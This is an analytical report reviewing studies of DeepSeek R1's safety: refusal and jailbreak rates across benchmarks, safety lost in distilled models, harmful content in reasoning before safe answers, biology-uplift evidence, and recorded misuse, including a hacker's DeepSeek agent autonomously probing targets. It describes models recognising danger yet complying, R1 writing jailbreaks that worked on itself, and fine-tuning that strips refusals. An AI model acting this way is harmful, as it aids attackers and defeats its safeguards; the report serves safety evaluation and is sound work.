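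The team tested DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter distilled model, made from Meta's Llama 3.3, rather than R1 itself, despite the paper's title, because the full model was too large for its server. The team used o3-mini through OpenAI's service, where a filter rejected 565 of the requests, apparently before they reached the model, and counted all 565 as safe. The tenfold difference is therefore between a modified Llama with no filter and an OpenAI model with one.

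The same researchers had already sent these requests to GPT-4 and GPT-4o before OpenAI's service had that filter, which allows a fairer comparison. Their automatic grader, GPT-3.5, flagged 59 responses from GPT-4, 79 from GPT-4o and 161 from the distilled model, about twice GPT-4o's count.

Arrieta and colleagues also read every response that the grader had flagged or was unsure about. They overturned 13 of the 161 flags against the DeepSeek model and seven of the 20 against o3-mini. They did not read the responses marked safe, so the totals of unsafe responses for both models could be too low. The distilled model's safety varied with the writing style of the request. Requests in slang or uncommon dialects made up a third of the total but led to only 8% of the unsafe responses, while requests using technical language or role-play led to unsafe responses much more often.

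### R1 against V3

DeepSeek made R1 and V3 from the same base model, V3-Base, but gave each its own further training, including safety training. V3 is therefore not exactly R1 before its reasoning training. If R1 refuses less than V3, the cause could be reasoning or a difference in safety training.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, tested the full R1 and V3 on public benchmarks. The largest, AirBench, has 5,694 requests that break government regulations or company policies. Another covers 377 cyberattack techniques, and a third has 500 tasks in which the model writes or runs code. GPT-4o graded the answers, and on these three benchmarks an answer counted as safe only if nothing in it helped with the request. The researchers came from two University of California campuses and Cisco, and Cisco helped fund the work, so the study is not fully independent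 of Cisco's own test.

Ying, Zheng and colleagues wrote 3,100 test cases based on a Chinese government standard for AI services and ran them in Chinese and English for *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025). The team, led from Beihang University in Beijing, used GPT-4o and a Qwen model as graders and checked a sample by hand. Zhang, Lei and colleagues used a benchmark built on the same standard for *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025). They work for China Unicom, a telecoms company rather than a university, but they describe their benchmark and scoring in enough detail for the paper to be included here.

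The table converts the results to the share of responses that the graders counted as unsafe, except in the last row. The figures for Ying and colleagues are averages over four categories of harm.

| Study | Test | R1 | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | DeepSeek's own questions, no filter | 25.2% | 17.6% |
| Ying and colleagues | Direct requests in English | 62.2% | 12.9% |
| Ying and colleagues | Direct requests in Chinese | 22.5% | 9.3% |
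| Zhou and colleagues | AirBench | 48.4% | 61.2% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Cyberattack techniques | 92.6% | 85.4% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Code tasks | 50.4% | 17.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Jailbreaks | 73.9% | 84.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Risky questions in Chinese, share not refused | 32.4% | 40.2% |

R1 did worse than V3 on five of the seven tests without jailbreaks. The results differ most between AirBench, where R1 was safer, and the English test by Ying and colleagues, where it was far less safe. R1's rates of unsafe answers were fairly close, at 48% on AirBench and 62% on the English test, while V3's were 61% and 13%. Both teams used GPT-4o as a grader, so the difference more likely comes from the requests and the rule for what counts as unsafe.

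Jailbreaks reversed the order, with R1 resisting them slightly better than V3 in Zhou and colleagues' test of 810 prompts. Ying and colleagues found the same with 1,000 jailbreak prompts and had people evaluate all the responses. V3's attack success rate was 95–100% in many categories, while R1's was typically 80–95%. Zhou and colleagues saw cases in which R1 identified the danger in its reasoning and then gave a fairly safe answer, which could account for the difference. In other cases it identified the danger but complied anyway, or the jailbreak led it to accept the request.

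Ying and colleagues attribute R1's worse results on direct requests to its visible reasoning. Their jailbreak results don't fit this explanation well, because V3 did worse than R1 even though it shows no reasoning. DeepSeek may simply have done less safety training on R1. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* calls R1's weaknesses unsurprising because the model had not had extensive safety training. It also reports that R1 could write jailbreaks that worked on R1 itself and on small models from Google and Meta.

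R1's unsafe answers tended to be more thorough than V3's. Zhou and colleagues took the AirBench requests that both models had answered unsafely and scored the answers with reward models, which are trained to rate how helpful a response is. R1's answers scored higher. In 200 simulated phishing conversations, R1 also scored higher for persuasive skill, 2.89 out of 5 against V3's 2.17. These ratings are automatic, and a reward model can easily score an answer higher for its length and tidy structure even when it is no more helpful.

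OpenAI's o3-mini was much safer than both DeepSeek models on all of these benchmarks, and it refused only slightly more harmless questions than R1. Of 250 harmless questions that sound alarming, o3-mini fully or partly refused 18, compared with ten for R1.

### Distilled models and their originals

Because the distilled models' originals are public, researchers can compare the models before and after reasoning training, but five of the six had few refusals to lose. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists the models DeepSeek started from, and those five were base models that had not been through the safety training given to a finished chat model. Only the 70B model began as a finished assistant, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

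Comparing the 70B model with that Llama model does suggest a loss of safety. Zhou and colleagues found safety rates of 46% for the distilled model and 53% for Llama on AirBench, and 43% and 70% on the code tasks. Chance can't explain either gap. On cyberattack techniques the rates were 22% and 27%, but with 377 requests, a gap that size would arise by chance about one time in eight. Zhou and colleagues write that distillation compromised safety in all their tests, but jailbreaks succeeded less often against the distilled model (75%) than against Llama (82%).

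Jiang and colleagues, most of them at the University of Washington, compared the same two models by having GPT-4o judge 350 pairs of answers. On safety, it preferred Llama's answer in 45.7% of pairs and the distilled model's in 32.3%. The pairs came from responses that another grader had already flagged, so the percentages measure which model's bad answers were worse, not how often each model failed.

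In their main test, Jiang and colleagues gave 12 reasoning models 310 direct harmful requests from a public set called StrongReject and 250 jailbreak prompts from another, WildJailbreak. At temperature 0, R1 answered 84.7% of the direct requests safely. The distilled models ranged from 19.2% for the smallest to 55.3% for the 70B. A distilled model run on a laptop as "R1" therefore probably answers harmful requests much more often than R1 itself. Some of this gap could come from a filter on DeepSeek's service, which would have raised R1's score. Jiang and colleagues took R1's default settings from DeepSeek's official API, which suggests that they queried that service.

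The same table has a useful natural experiment. QwQ-32B-Preview, from Alibaba, and Sky-T1, from the NovaSky project, are both reasoning models made from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. QwQ answered 97.1% of the direct requests safely and Sky-T1 51.4%. Whatever reasoning training does to refusals, a developer can evidently do it and keep them, at least for plain requests. (Ying and colleagues found QwQ-32B less safe than R1, but they tested a later version.)

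Researchers have since tested how learning to reason affects safety by taking a model with safety training, giving it only reasoning examples, and comparing its safety before and after. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a project on training data for reasoning, found that this made Qwen2.5 models less safe. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) uses a similar design with 10,000 examples from a distilled DeepSeek collection. A keyword search flagged only 146 of them, nearly all because they mentioned ricin in a chemistry or science problem, so any loss of safety after training on such data can't come from learning harmful answers.

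The usual explanation, summarised in *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), is that further training on any subject changes some of the weights that produce refusals, so the model gradually loses its tendency to refuse. The paper adds that a model can also reason its way out of refusing. *ThinkSafe* (January 2026) treats the loss of refusals as an established problem and focuses on ways to repair it.

An experiment by Jiang and colleagues suggests that some of the tendency to refuse remains in the distilled models. When they forced the models to skip their reasoning, the share of safe responses to direct requests rose from 19.2% to 95.2% for the smallest model and from 55.3% to 99.7% for the 70B model. They interpret this as a safety instinct that reasoning overrides. The increase may be partly an artefact, because an automatic grader can score a useless reply as safe. Ying and colleagues saw this with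 DeepSeek's image-reading model, which often replied to attacks with strings of meaningless words that the grader scored as safe.

This evidence partly supports Cisco's suggestion that DeepSeek's training methods weakened its safeguards. Training a model on reasoning examples without safety examples probably makes it less likely to refuse harmful requests, and this likely happened to the 70B distilled model. The cause of the full R1's weak safeguards is still unclear.

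### Harmful reasoning behind a safe answer

R1's reasoning can include information that its final answer withholds. Zhou and colleagues describe responses in which the model works through ways to do what the user asked, notes near the end that the request is illegal, and politely declines in its final answer. Those methods are still visible to anyone who can see the reasoning.

To measure this, they graded R1's reasoning and its final answers separately.

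| Test | Safe final answers | Safe reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| AirBench | 51.6% | 48.5% |
| Cyberattack techniques | 7.4% | 4.8% |
| Code tasks | 49.6% | 38.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 33.2% | 18.9% |

The difference between the columns is a minimum for how often unsafe reasoning came before a safe answer, since responses with safe reasoning and an unsafe answer pull the other way. On jailbreaks, then, it happened at least 14% of the time. (The paper's separate jailbreak table implies that 26% of R1's final answers were safe, not 33%, and does not explain the difference.)

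Jiang and colleagues counted the combinations directly, pooling R1 with its six distilled models. On direct requests, 41.1% of responses were safe throughout and 22.4% had unsafe reasoning followed by a safe answer. Among the responses that a reader of final answers alone would call safe, the share with unsafe reasoning was

22.4 ÷ (41.1 + 22.4) ≈ 35%.

On jailbreak prompts it was 14%. For direct requests, safe reasoning was followed by an unsafe answer only 4% of the time.

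R1 shows users its reasoning as well as its final answer, so a test or filter that checks only final answers will miss some of what users see. Jiang and colleagues left out OpenAI's o-series models because OpenAI does not show users their full reasoning. A company that hosts R1 can also hide the reasoning, or check it before showing it, but a person running a private copy sees all of it.

How much this matters depends on what the reasoning contains. In the example that Zhou and colleagues print, R1 lists general ways that attackers get into networks, all familiar from news reports, before it refuses. In milder cases, the model spots the problem early and mentions only general information while it looks for something harmless to offer. Both can count as unsafe reasoning. *HarmThoughts* (2026) tries to measure this more finely by labelling each sentence according to whether it moves towards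 or away from complying. It includes 545 pieces of reasoning from two distilled R1 models. The pieces average about 43 sentences each, so a single verdict on a whole piece leaves out a lot.

### Chinese and English

Ying and colleagues report that DeepSeek's models gave unsafe answers more often in English than in Chinese, by an average of 21.7 percentage points. *Safety in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey of the field, repeats the figure as a finding about DeepSeek models in general. The figure averages two very different gaps, 39.8 points for R1 and 3.6 points for V3.

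The gap is thus almost entirely in R1's results. Ying and colleagues suggest that safety training does not carry over well between languages. That may be true of R1, but V3's safety training seems to have carried over well. The survey also cites a test of R1 in Spanish, in which up to 31.7% of responses were biased or unsafe. That figure falls between R1's Chinese and English results, but the test used different requests.

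The Chinese standard counts terrorism, discrimination and invasion of privacy as unsafe, as most testers would, but it also includes subversion of state power and other breaches of "core socialist values". Zhang and colleagues asked R1 whether a forum post assigning a disputed reef to the Philippines amounted to inciting secession. R1 ignored the multiple-choice options and recited the Chinese government's position, which the researchers describe as a safe response. CAISI might well have counted the same reply as a misleading party narrative.

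That reply may also help explain why R1 did worse than V3 at identifying risky content in the multiple-choice test, with 71% correct against 84%, even though it refused more of the risky questions. If the scoring required a letter, each such reply would have counted as an error.

The two Chinese studies disagree about how often R1 causes harm. Zhang and colleagues report a harm rate of 0% in Chinese, while Ying and colleagues, working from the same government standard, found 22.5% of R1's Chinese answers unsafe. The scoring probably accounts for much of the difference, because Zhang and colleagues' measure evidently leaves out answers that they themselves consider bad. They print an exchange in which R1 suggests ways to practise age discrimination and present it as a failure, but still report a 0% harm rate for discrimination.

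### Why one model has so many scores

On direct requests in English, the share of R1's responses that graders judged unsafe ranged from 15% on StrongReject to 93% on the cyberattack techniques. Most of that spread comes from differences in the requests. A blunt demand for something obviously forbidden is easy to recognise, while a technical question about one step of an attack can look like ordinary security work. The distilled 7B model's results also varied with the requests, but less widely. It scored 30.5 for harmful responses on HarmBench in the OpenThoughts tests, and Jiang and colleagues found 64% of its StrongReject answers unsafe.

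Cisco's 100% is higher than any jailbreak result for R1 in these studies. Jiang and colleagues, also using a temperature of 0, found that 37% of R1's responses to jailbreak prompts were unsafe. Their prompts were fixed in advance and they sent each one once in that test, whereas Cisco's program could make repeated attempts. Repeating a fixed prompt also makes at least one unsafe response more likely. When they sent R1 each of 50 jailbreak prompts five times at its default temperature, 72% of the responses were safe, but only 56% of the prompts got five safe responses.

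The gap between DeepSeek and its rivals also depends on the test. CAISI reported a twelvefold gap in agent hijacking. In a simpler text-only test of hidden instructions, Zhou and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 61% of the time against R1 and 44% against o3-mini. CAISI used a later DeepSeek model, newer American models and a simulated working environment, any of which could have widened the gap.

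Automatic grading adds error to all of these results. Jiang and colleagues checked it most carefully, labelling 360 responses from six reasoning models by hand and comparing four graders with the labels. The best grader, a Meta model called Llama Guard, matched the human labels 88% of the time, and a search for refusal phrases matched them 70% of the time. These figures exclude 88 responses, almost a quarter of the total, because the labellers could not decide whether they were safe.

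## Whether answering harmful requests made R1 dangerous

In most of the tests, R1 answered harmful requests more readily than the American models tested alongside it. None of the testers reported checking whether those answers were correct, so the refusal figures alone can't show that R1 was dangerous. The table covers the refusal and jailbreak tests.

| Tester | Model | Weights or API | Requests | Number | Compared with | Accuracy checked | Published |
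|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | R1, size not stated | Not stated | Jailbreaks | 50 | Five American models | Not reported | Success rates |
| Enkrypt AI | R1 | Not stated | Mostly disguised | Not stated | o1, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus | Not reported | Rates, ratios, one example per category |
| Anthropic, reported by Clark | R1-0528 | Not stated | Direct | 24 | Two Claude 4 models | Not reported | Refusal counts |
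| CAISI | R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | Weights | Jailbreaks | Not in NIST's summary | American models | Not in NIST's summary | Summary and full report |
| University teams | R1, V3, distilled models | Varied | Direct and jailbreaks | Up to 5,694 per benchmark | Mainly o3-mini and Llama | No, though one team rated helpfulness automatically | Methods, often with the prompts |

Anthropic tested R1's knowledge of biology separately from the 24 questions and concluded that the R1 models created no materially new national security risk. If that is right, the low refusal rate was a flaw that did little damage at the time. People who disagree usually base their arguments on effort and scale, not on R1's knowledge.

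### How a refusal could prevent harm

An attacker whose request for malware is refused has to rephrase it, learn a jailbreak or find another model. This takes time, and many people are not good at it. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) found that the main way of using AI on cybercrime forums was "unstructured prompting", in which people ask for malware or exploit code as if typing a query into a search engine. A model that refuses plain requests would stop some of these people. R1 probably stopped a few, since by DeepSeek's own scoring it gave unsafe answers to only about a quarter of plain unsafe questions.

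Small savings of effort add up when many people use a model. A rough way to think about it is

extra attacks = people who try × share who get an answer × added chance of success per answer.

Suppose 10,000 people ask a model for help with an attack, and a useful answer raises each person's chance of success by one in a thousand. A model that answers 90% of them adds nine successful attacks, compared with two for a model that answers 20%. If the answers are no better than a web search, neither model adds any. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why refusals matter more as models become more capable.

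*Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that DeepSeek gave up protections for speed and influence, making misuse more likely. It also concedes that misusing models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made attackers more efficient, for example by helping them write more convincing phishing emails, but gave them no new kinds of attack. This weakens the case against R1, because a model of similar ability with fewer refusals would probably give attackers the same efficiency with less trouble.

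Answering a request is enough to enable some harms. A phishing email only has to be convincing, and a threatening message takes no expertise. In its harmful-output test, Enkrypt AI found R1 most vulnerable on criminal planning, guns, illegal weapons and controlled substances. A lot of information on these subjects is already public, but a model can collect it and fit it to one person's plans. A written answer about biological weapons, however, is little use to someone who can't do the laboratory work.

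### Whether R1 changed what people could get

The case that R1's refusals hardly mattered in early 2025 rests on three claims: R1 wasn't capable enough to add much, people could already download similar models, and anyone could remove the refusals from a downloaded copy.

The claim about similar models is partly right, since Cisco's result for Llama 3.1 showed that a large open model with weak safeguards already existed. But R1 was probably better at reasoning than any other open-weight model of the time, so its release in January 2025 helped anyone whose plans needed that ability.

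The same claim can justify a long series of releases. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI assessed gpt-oss before publishing its weights. They emphasized the difference gpt-oss would make compared with existing models, because a developer can do little about open weights after release. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level, which contributed to the decision to release it. R1-0528 was one of the models in that comparison, so DeepSeek's release had become part of the baseline for judging OpenAI's. Even if each such comparison is correct, small increases can add up to a large one. If every new open model scored five points above the best earlier one, ten releases would add 50 points.

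The claim about removing refusals is correct for people who run their own copy. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss extra training that brought its refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to 0% while maintaining its performance on general benchmarks. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but those assumptions covered the whole project, which also included trying to make the model better at biology and hacking. Other people had already published "uncensored" versions of many open models. Once one skilled person publishes such a version, everyone else can download it, which is why CAISI later called its own refusal results a lower bound on misuse.

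R1's refusals still had some value because most people reached the full model through DeepSeek or another host, where they couldn't change the weights. Stronger refusals would have made a difference there, especially to the people on crime forums who type in plain requests, but they would have done much less to stop a well-equipped group that wanted a private copy.

### What R1 knew about biology

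The remaining claim, that R1 wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, has the most evidence in biology, though two American companies reported rather different findings. In Anthropic's pathogen tests, both R1 models performed far worse than the Claude models of the time.

Wallace and colleagues found a much smaller gap between R1-0528 and the American models they tested. They worked with SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation whose questions Anthropic also uses, on four tests that included virology troubleshooting and knowledge of human pathogens. OpenAI had trained versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology. On average, these versions scored about the same as OpenAI's o3 and only three to five points above R1-0528 with a web browser. Wallace and colleagues published the individual scores only in a chart.

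OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level of biological risk, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. R1-0528 was therefore probably below that level too, but perhaps not by much. By August 2025, OpenAI was treating its newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as having reached the High level.

The two companies used different tests, and Clark did not mention giving R1-0528 a browser, which Wallace and colleagues say substantially improves results in biology. Each company also had a reason to prefer its own findings, since a capable R1-0528 made OpenAI's release of gpt-oss look less important, and a weak one supported Anthropic's argument that export controls were holding DeepSeek back. SecureBio's involvement makes OpenAI's comparison a little easier to trust.

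Results also varied by task. The specially trained gpt-oss did better than human experts on written questions about planning biological attacks, and R1-0528's score was too close to gpt-oss's to distinguish the two. Gpt-oss did worse than the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, and R1-0528 did slightly worse than gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues warn that their results underestimate what a determined attacker could get from R1-0528, because they gave it none of the extra training.

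R1-0528 could therefore write well about biology but was less good at working out why an experiment had gone wrong, which is what a beginner in a laboratory needs help with.

### A trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured uplift in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers (filters for dangerous content) were off.

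The participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The tasks used a virus common in gene therapy to model the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The participants received no protocol, so they had to work out the method themselves and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models managed it (5.2%), and so did five of the 76 without (6.6%):

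uplift = 5.2% − 6.6% = −1.4 percentage points.

This estimate is very imprecise because there were only nine successes in total. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to about 7 points better. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, but the work turned out to be much harder. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

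Other measures suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded at cell culture, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Because so few people had finished, the researchers added another analysis and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

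The participants' records help explain why the benefit was small. The models gave usable instructions for cell culture, but for the DNA work they often supplied wrong sequences and materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos can show how to handle cells, which a chat assistant can only describe.

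R1 was not in the trial, and the researchers blocked models from other companies. But participants did have Claude Sonnet 4, which scored far higher than R1 on Anthropic's pathogen tests. If stronger models with their filters off gave novices a modest benefit at most, R1 would probably have given them less. This evidence is indirect, but it is a good reason to doubt that R1's answers to harmful requests made it possible for a beginner to build a biological weapon.

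The trial's results don't carry over to a trained biologist, who can spot a wrong sequence and ask a better question. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, both of which a real attacker would have to do. The trial has little bearing on hacking, where an attacker can run a model's code within seconds and see whether it works.

The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI helped found. Hong and colleagues say the funders gave advice but had no authority over the design. The researchers also registered the trial in advance and kept the people assessing the results from knowing who had used AI.

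### Recorded misuse of DeepSeek's models

Nobody appears to have publicly traced a serious harm to R1's failure to refuse harmful requests. Hackers and propagandists have used DeepSeek's models, but published accounts usually don't make clear which version they used, and in most cases the attackers had other tools that could have done the same job.

GigaLaw's *Report Says Chinese, Russian Hackers Using ChatGPT, DeepSeek* (2025) summarises an early example from OpenAI, which reported that users linked to China and Russia had combined ChatGPT with other models, including DeepSeek's, for phishing campaigns and covert influence operations. These users got at least some help from ChatGPT, which had stronger safeguards.

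The strongest claims come from TeamT5, a Taiwanese security research firm. According to NDTV's *Chinese hackers use DeepSeek to scale up cyberattacks, researchers say*, TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs in 2026 showing that hackers affiliated with the Chinese government used DeepSeek throughout their operations. One group used it to write exploit code, and another used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. A third attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that was probably DeepSeek's. The report doesn't say whether that attack succeeded. Mapping domains is routine work for network administrators, so even a cautious model might well have helped with it.

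TeamT5 says that state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for mundane tasks and for developing malware. But the groups may also have changed in other ways over that period. The researchers couldn't always tell which model a group had used, so the increase can't be attributed to DeepSeek alone.

Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, said that hackers choose DeepSeek because it is "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails", and that Western models take much more effort to bypass. This supports the argument about effort, but the researchers also mentioned DeepSeek's low running costs and ease of customisation, which would attract hackers even if the model refused more often. Western safeguards did not stop every hacker either. NDTV reports that one group, posing as an engineer running a security test, used Claude to move through a Taiwanese technology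 company's systems, and that a seller of hacking software used ChatGPT while attacking a Western think tank.

Unit 42 published the most detailed case. A hacker in Zhuhai, China, had connected a DeepSeek model to software that let it search for targets, download attack code and try it without supervision. In a session on 7 May 2026, the model sampled about 100 entries from a list of 25,209 possible targets in China and checked roughly 40. Three were running vulnerable software versions, but their settings blocked the attack. An earlier attempt against different software had also failed.

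The same hacker did the confirmed damage by hand, not through the DeepSeek agent. Unit 42 confirmed that he or she had stolen data from three organisations and run commands on 11 other systems, using conventional methods. There were also signs that the hacker had used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in folders linked to the successful attacks, but no chat logs survived to confirm it.

Unit 42 says the DeepSeek agent did hundreds of hours of manual analysis in minutes. That seems too generous, since the search checked about 40 addresses and an ordinary script can look up version numbers just as quickly. The agent's choice of a new target after the first attempt failed is more impressive, because a simple script would have stopped. Unit 42 also warns that the attacks failed narrowly and would have worked on systems with weaker settings.

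The hacker used DeepSeek's own API instead of a private copy, so the company was running the model and could have refused the requests or closed the account. The argument that refusals in open-weight models don't matter because anyone can remove them doesn't cover this case. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it believed belonged to the hacker. Unit 42 concludes that the hacker probably chose the most permissive model. Cost and convenience could also explain the choice, since the hacker reached DeepSeek directly but used a third-party service for the Western tools.

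Unit 42 does not name the DeepSeek version. It was probably not the January 2025 R1, because DeepSeek had released several newer models by then. The case is therefore better evidence about how attackers treat a permissive model than about R1.

Some scams use only DeepSeek's name. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) describes criminals who imitate DeepSeek, ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude to steal passwords and money or to install malware. A higher refusal rate would not prevent these scams, because they work without the victims ever using the real model.

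The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future (2026) found that attackers across the wider criminal market used AI in the first half of 2026 mainly to improve existing malware and intrusion methods, not to run fully autonomous attacks.

The public record surely misses some misuse. A person who runs R1 on a private server leaves no chat logs with DeepSeek or any other company. Unit 42 learned about the Zhuhai operation only because the AI agent accidentally put the hacker's files on the open internet. The lack of traced harm is good evidence that R1 did not cause an obvious disaster, but much weaker evidence that it did not contribute to phishing or fraud, because victims can rarely tell which model wrote a message.

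### Why the same refusal rate matters more now

DeepSeek's newer models know much more than R1 did. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52% on 107 text-only questions from a virology test, and gives 21.1% as the reference score for human experts. V4.1 Flash scored 60% on a SecureBio test about human pathogens, on which SecureBio says 31% is better than the median expert. The trial by Hong and colleagues gives reason not to treat these scores as evidence of laboratory skill, but it used models from mid-2025, and nobody has published a similar trial with models as strong as these.

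Anthropic's judgement of its own models has changed too. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark for refusals in biology, reports evidence that Claude Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with basic technical backgrounds pursue known types of biological weapon, though not experts seeking new ones. In computer security, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 rivalled leading American models on agent tasks at about half the running cost. An answer from a newer model therefore probably adds more to an attacker's chance of success than one from R1 did, and DeepSeek's safeguards still look weak. *Security Stress Test*, from the safety organisation FAR.AI, reports that low-skill attackers got past V4 Pro's safeguards at least 98% of the time in every area tested.

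*BioTIER* notes that broad safety filters may also block legitimate scientific questions, and it recommends different levels of access, so that verified researchers can get answers that the general public can't. A company can do this on its own servers, where it can check who is asking, but not with a downloaded copy, which gives every user the same answers.

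## What DeepSeek did in response

DeepSeek could not recall the R1 weights that people had already downloaded, but it could improve the filter on its own service, train later models to refuse more harmful requests, and answer its critics. It does not appear to have replied publicly to Cisco, Enkrypt AI, Anthropic or CAISI, but in September 2025 it published a detailed safety evaluation of R1. Without the filter, R1 did nearly as badly on DeepSeek's jailbreak tests as it had on those organizations' tests.

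### Replies and advance notice

TechCrunch reported that DeepSeek did not answer its questions about Anthropic's claim, and Euronews got no reply when it asked about Enkrypt AI's. This is only weak evidence about what DeepSeek's engineers were doing, since a company can fix a problem without discussing it.

There is also no public sign that any of the four testers shared its results with DeepSeek before publishing. Security researchers usually tell a product's maker about a flaw first, so that it can fix the flaw before attackers learn about it. Cisco and Enkrypt AI published only 11 days after R1's release, which left little time for this. With advance notice, DeepSeek could have blocked the attacks on its own service and pointed out any mistakes, such as a test of a distilled model in place of R1, though it could not have fixed copies on other people's machines. Some American developers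 have closer contact with government testers. Clark wrote that an agreement from August 2024 lets CAISI test Anthropic's models before and after release.

Some Chinese institutions took the problem seriously. In February 2025, Zhang and colleagues at the state-owned China Unicom cited Cisco's and Enkrypt AI's findings when they introduced their own test of R1, and wrote that Cisco's had revealed "critical safety flaws". In September, tech360.tv reported a warning about open models from a technical standards body associated with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The body said that publishing a model's weights would widen the impact of its flaws, "complicate repairs", and make it easier for criminals to train malicious models. It was discussing open models in general, not replying to the American tests, but CAISI later said something similar about open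 weights.

### Safety in the January paper

The original January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1* contains only a few sentences about safety training. In the last stage of training, which rewarded helpful and harmless answers, DeepSeek judged helpfulness on the final summary alone and harmlessness on the whole response, including the reasoning. The paper does not state how many training examples concerned safety or what DeepSeek counted as harmful, and none of its benchmarks measured safety.

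The only effect of safety training that DeepSeek reported was a lower score on Chinese SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions in Chinese. R1 scored 63.7%, while V3 scored 68.0%. DeepSeek said R1 scored lower because it tended to refuse certain questions after "safety RL" (reinforcement learning for safety), and that it could have scored over 70% without this training. DeepSeek did not say which questions R1 refused.

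R1 scored higher than V3 on the English version of SimpleQA, and DeepSeek mentioned no problem with refusals there. The safety training may have affected R1's behaviour more in Chinese than in English, which would fit Ying and colleagues' finding that R1 was much safer in Chinese.

### The evaluation in Nature

Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the paper on 17 September 2025, a week after Clark had told Congress that DeepSeek had not disclosed any testing before release. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek added details about the model's safety in response to the reviewers' comments. DeepSeek therefore probably wrote the new evaluation, which is in the paper's supplement, in response to the reviewers rather than to Cisco or Anthropic. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, said that without this kind of openness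 "it becomes very hard to evaluate whether these systems pose risks or not".

The supplement does not show that DeepSeek tested R1's safety before releasing it. The comparisons include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out about five weeks after R1, and DeepSeek took some of the scores from a public leaderboard in April 2025. By the time Nature published the results, DeepSeek had also released R1-0528 and V3.1.

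DeepSeek used six public benchmarks. It ran HarmBench and Do-Not-Answer itself and took the results for the other four from HELM, an independent evaluation platform at Stanford University. The six cover dangerous requests, social bias, attacks that Anthropic had collected, and excessive refusal. Higher scores indicate safer responses. The table shows HarmBench separately from the average of the other five.

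| Model | HarmBench | HarmBench without DeepSeek's filter | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.3 | 35.0 | 96.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning hidden | 96.3 | 58.0 | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.0 | 67.0 | 96.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.3 | – | 96.8 |
| o1 | 84.0 | – | 95.6 |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | – | 96.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.0 | – | 97.8 |

DeepSeek concluded that R1 was about as safe as other leading models. That conclusion rests mostly on five benchmarks that hardly distinguish the models, since every average falls between 95.6 and 97.8. On HarmBench, R1 did better than all four rivals with its filter but far worse than any of them without it.

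The overall average also understates how much R1 may depend on the filter. DeepSeek reports 95.0 with the filter and 85.9 without it, but it gives a separate unfiltered score only for HarmBench. The second average reuses the other five scores:

(97.5 + 96.6 + 96.2 + 95.3 + 94.8 + 35.0) / 6 = 85.9.

DeepSeek attributed R1's poor HarmBench result to copyright, and gave the example of a request for song lyrics that R1 had failed to refuse. Copyright can explain only part of it. A quarter of HarmBench's 400 text requests concern copyright, and a score of 35% means 260 unsafe responses if DeepSeek used all 400. Even if R1 failed every one of the 100 copyright requests, its failure rate on the rest was at least

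(260 − 100) / 300 ≈ 53%.

The filter's rules don't mention copyright either, yet the filter raised R1's score by 54 points.

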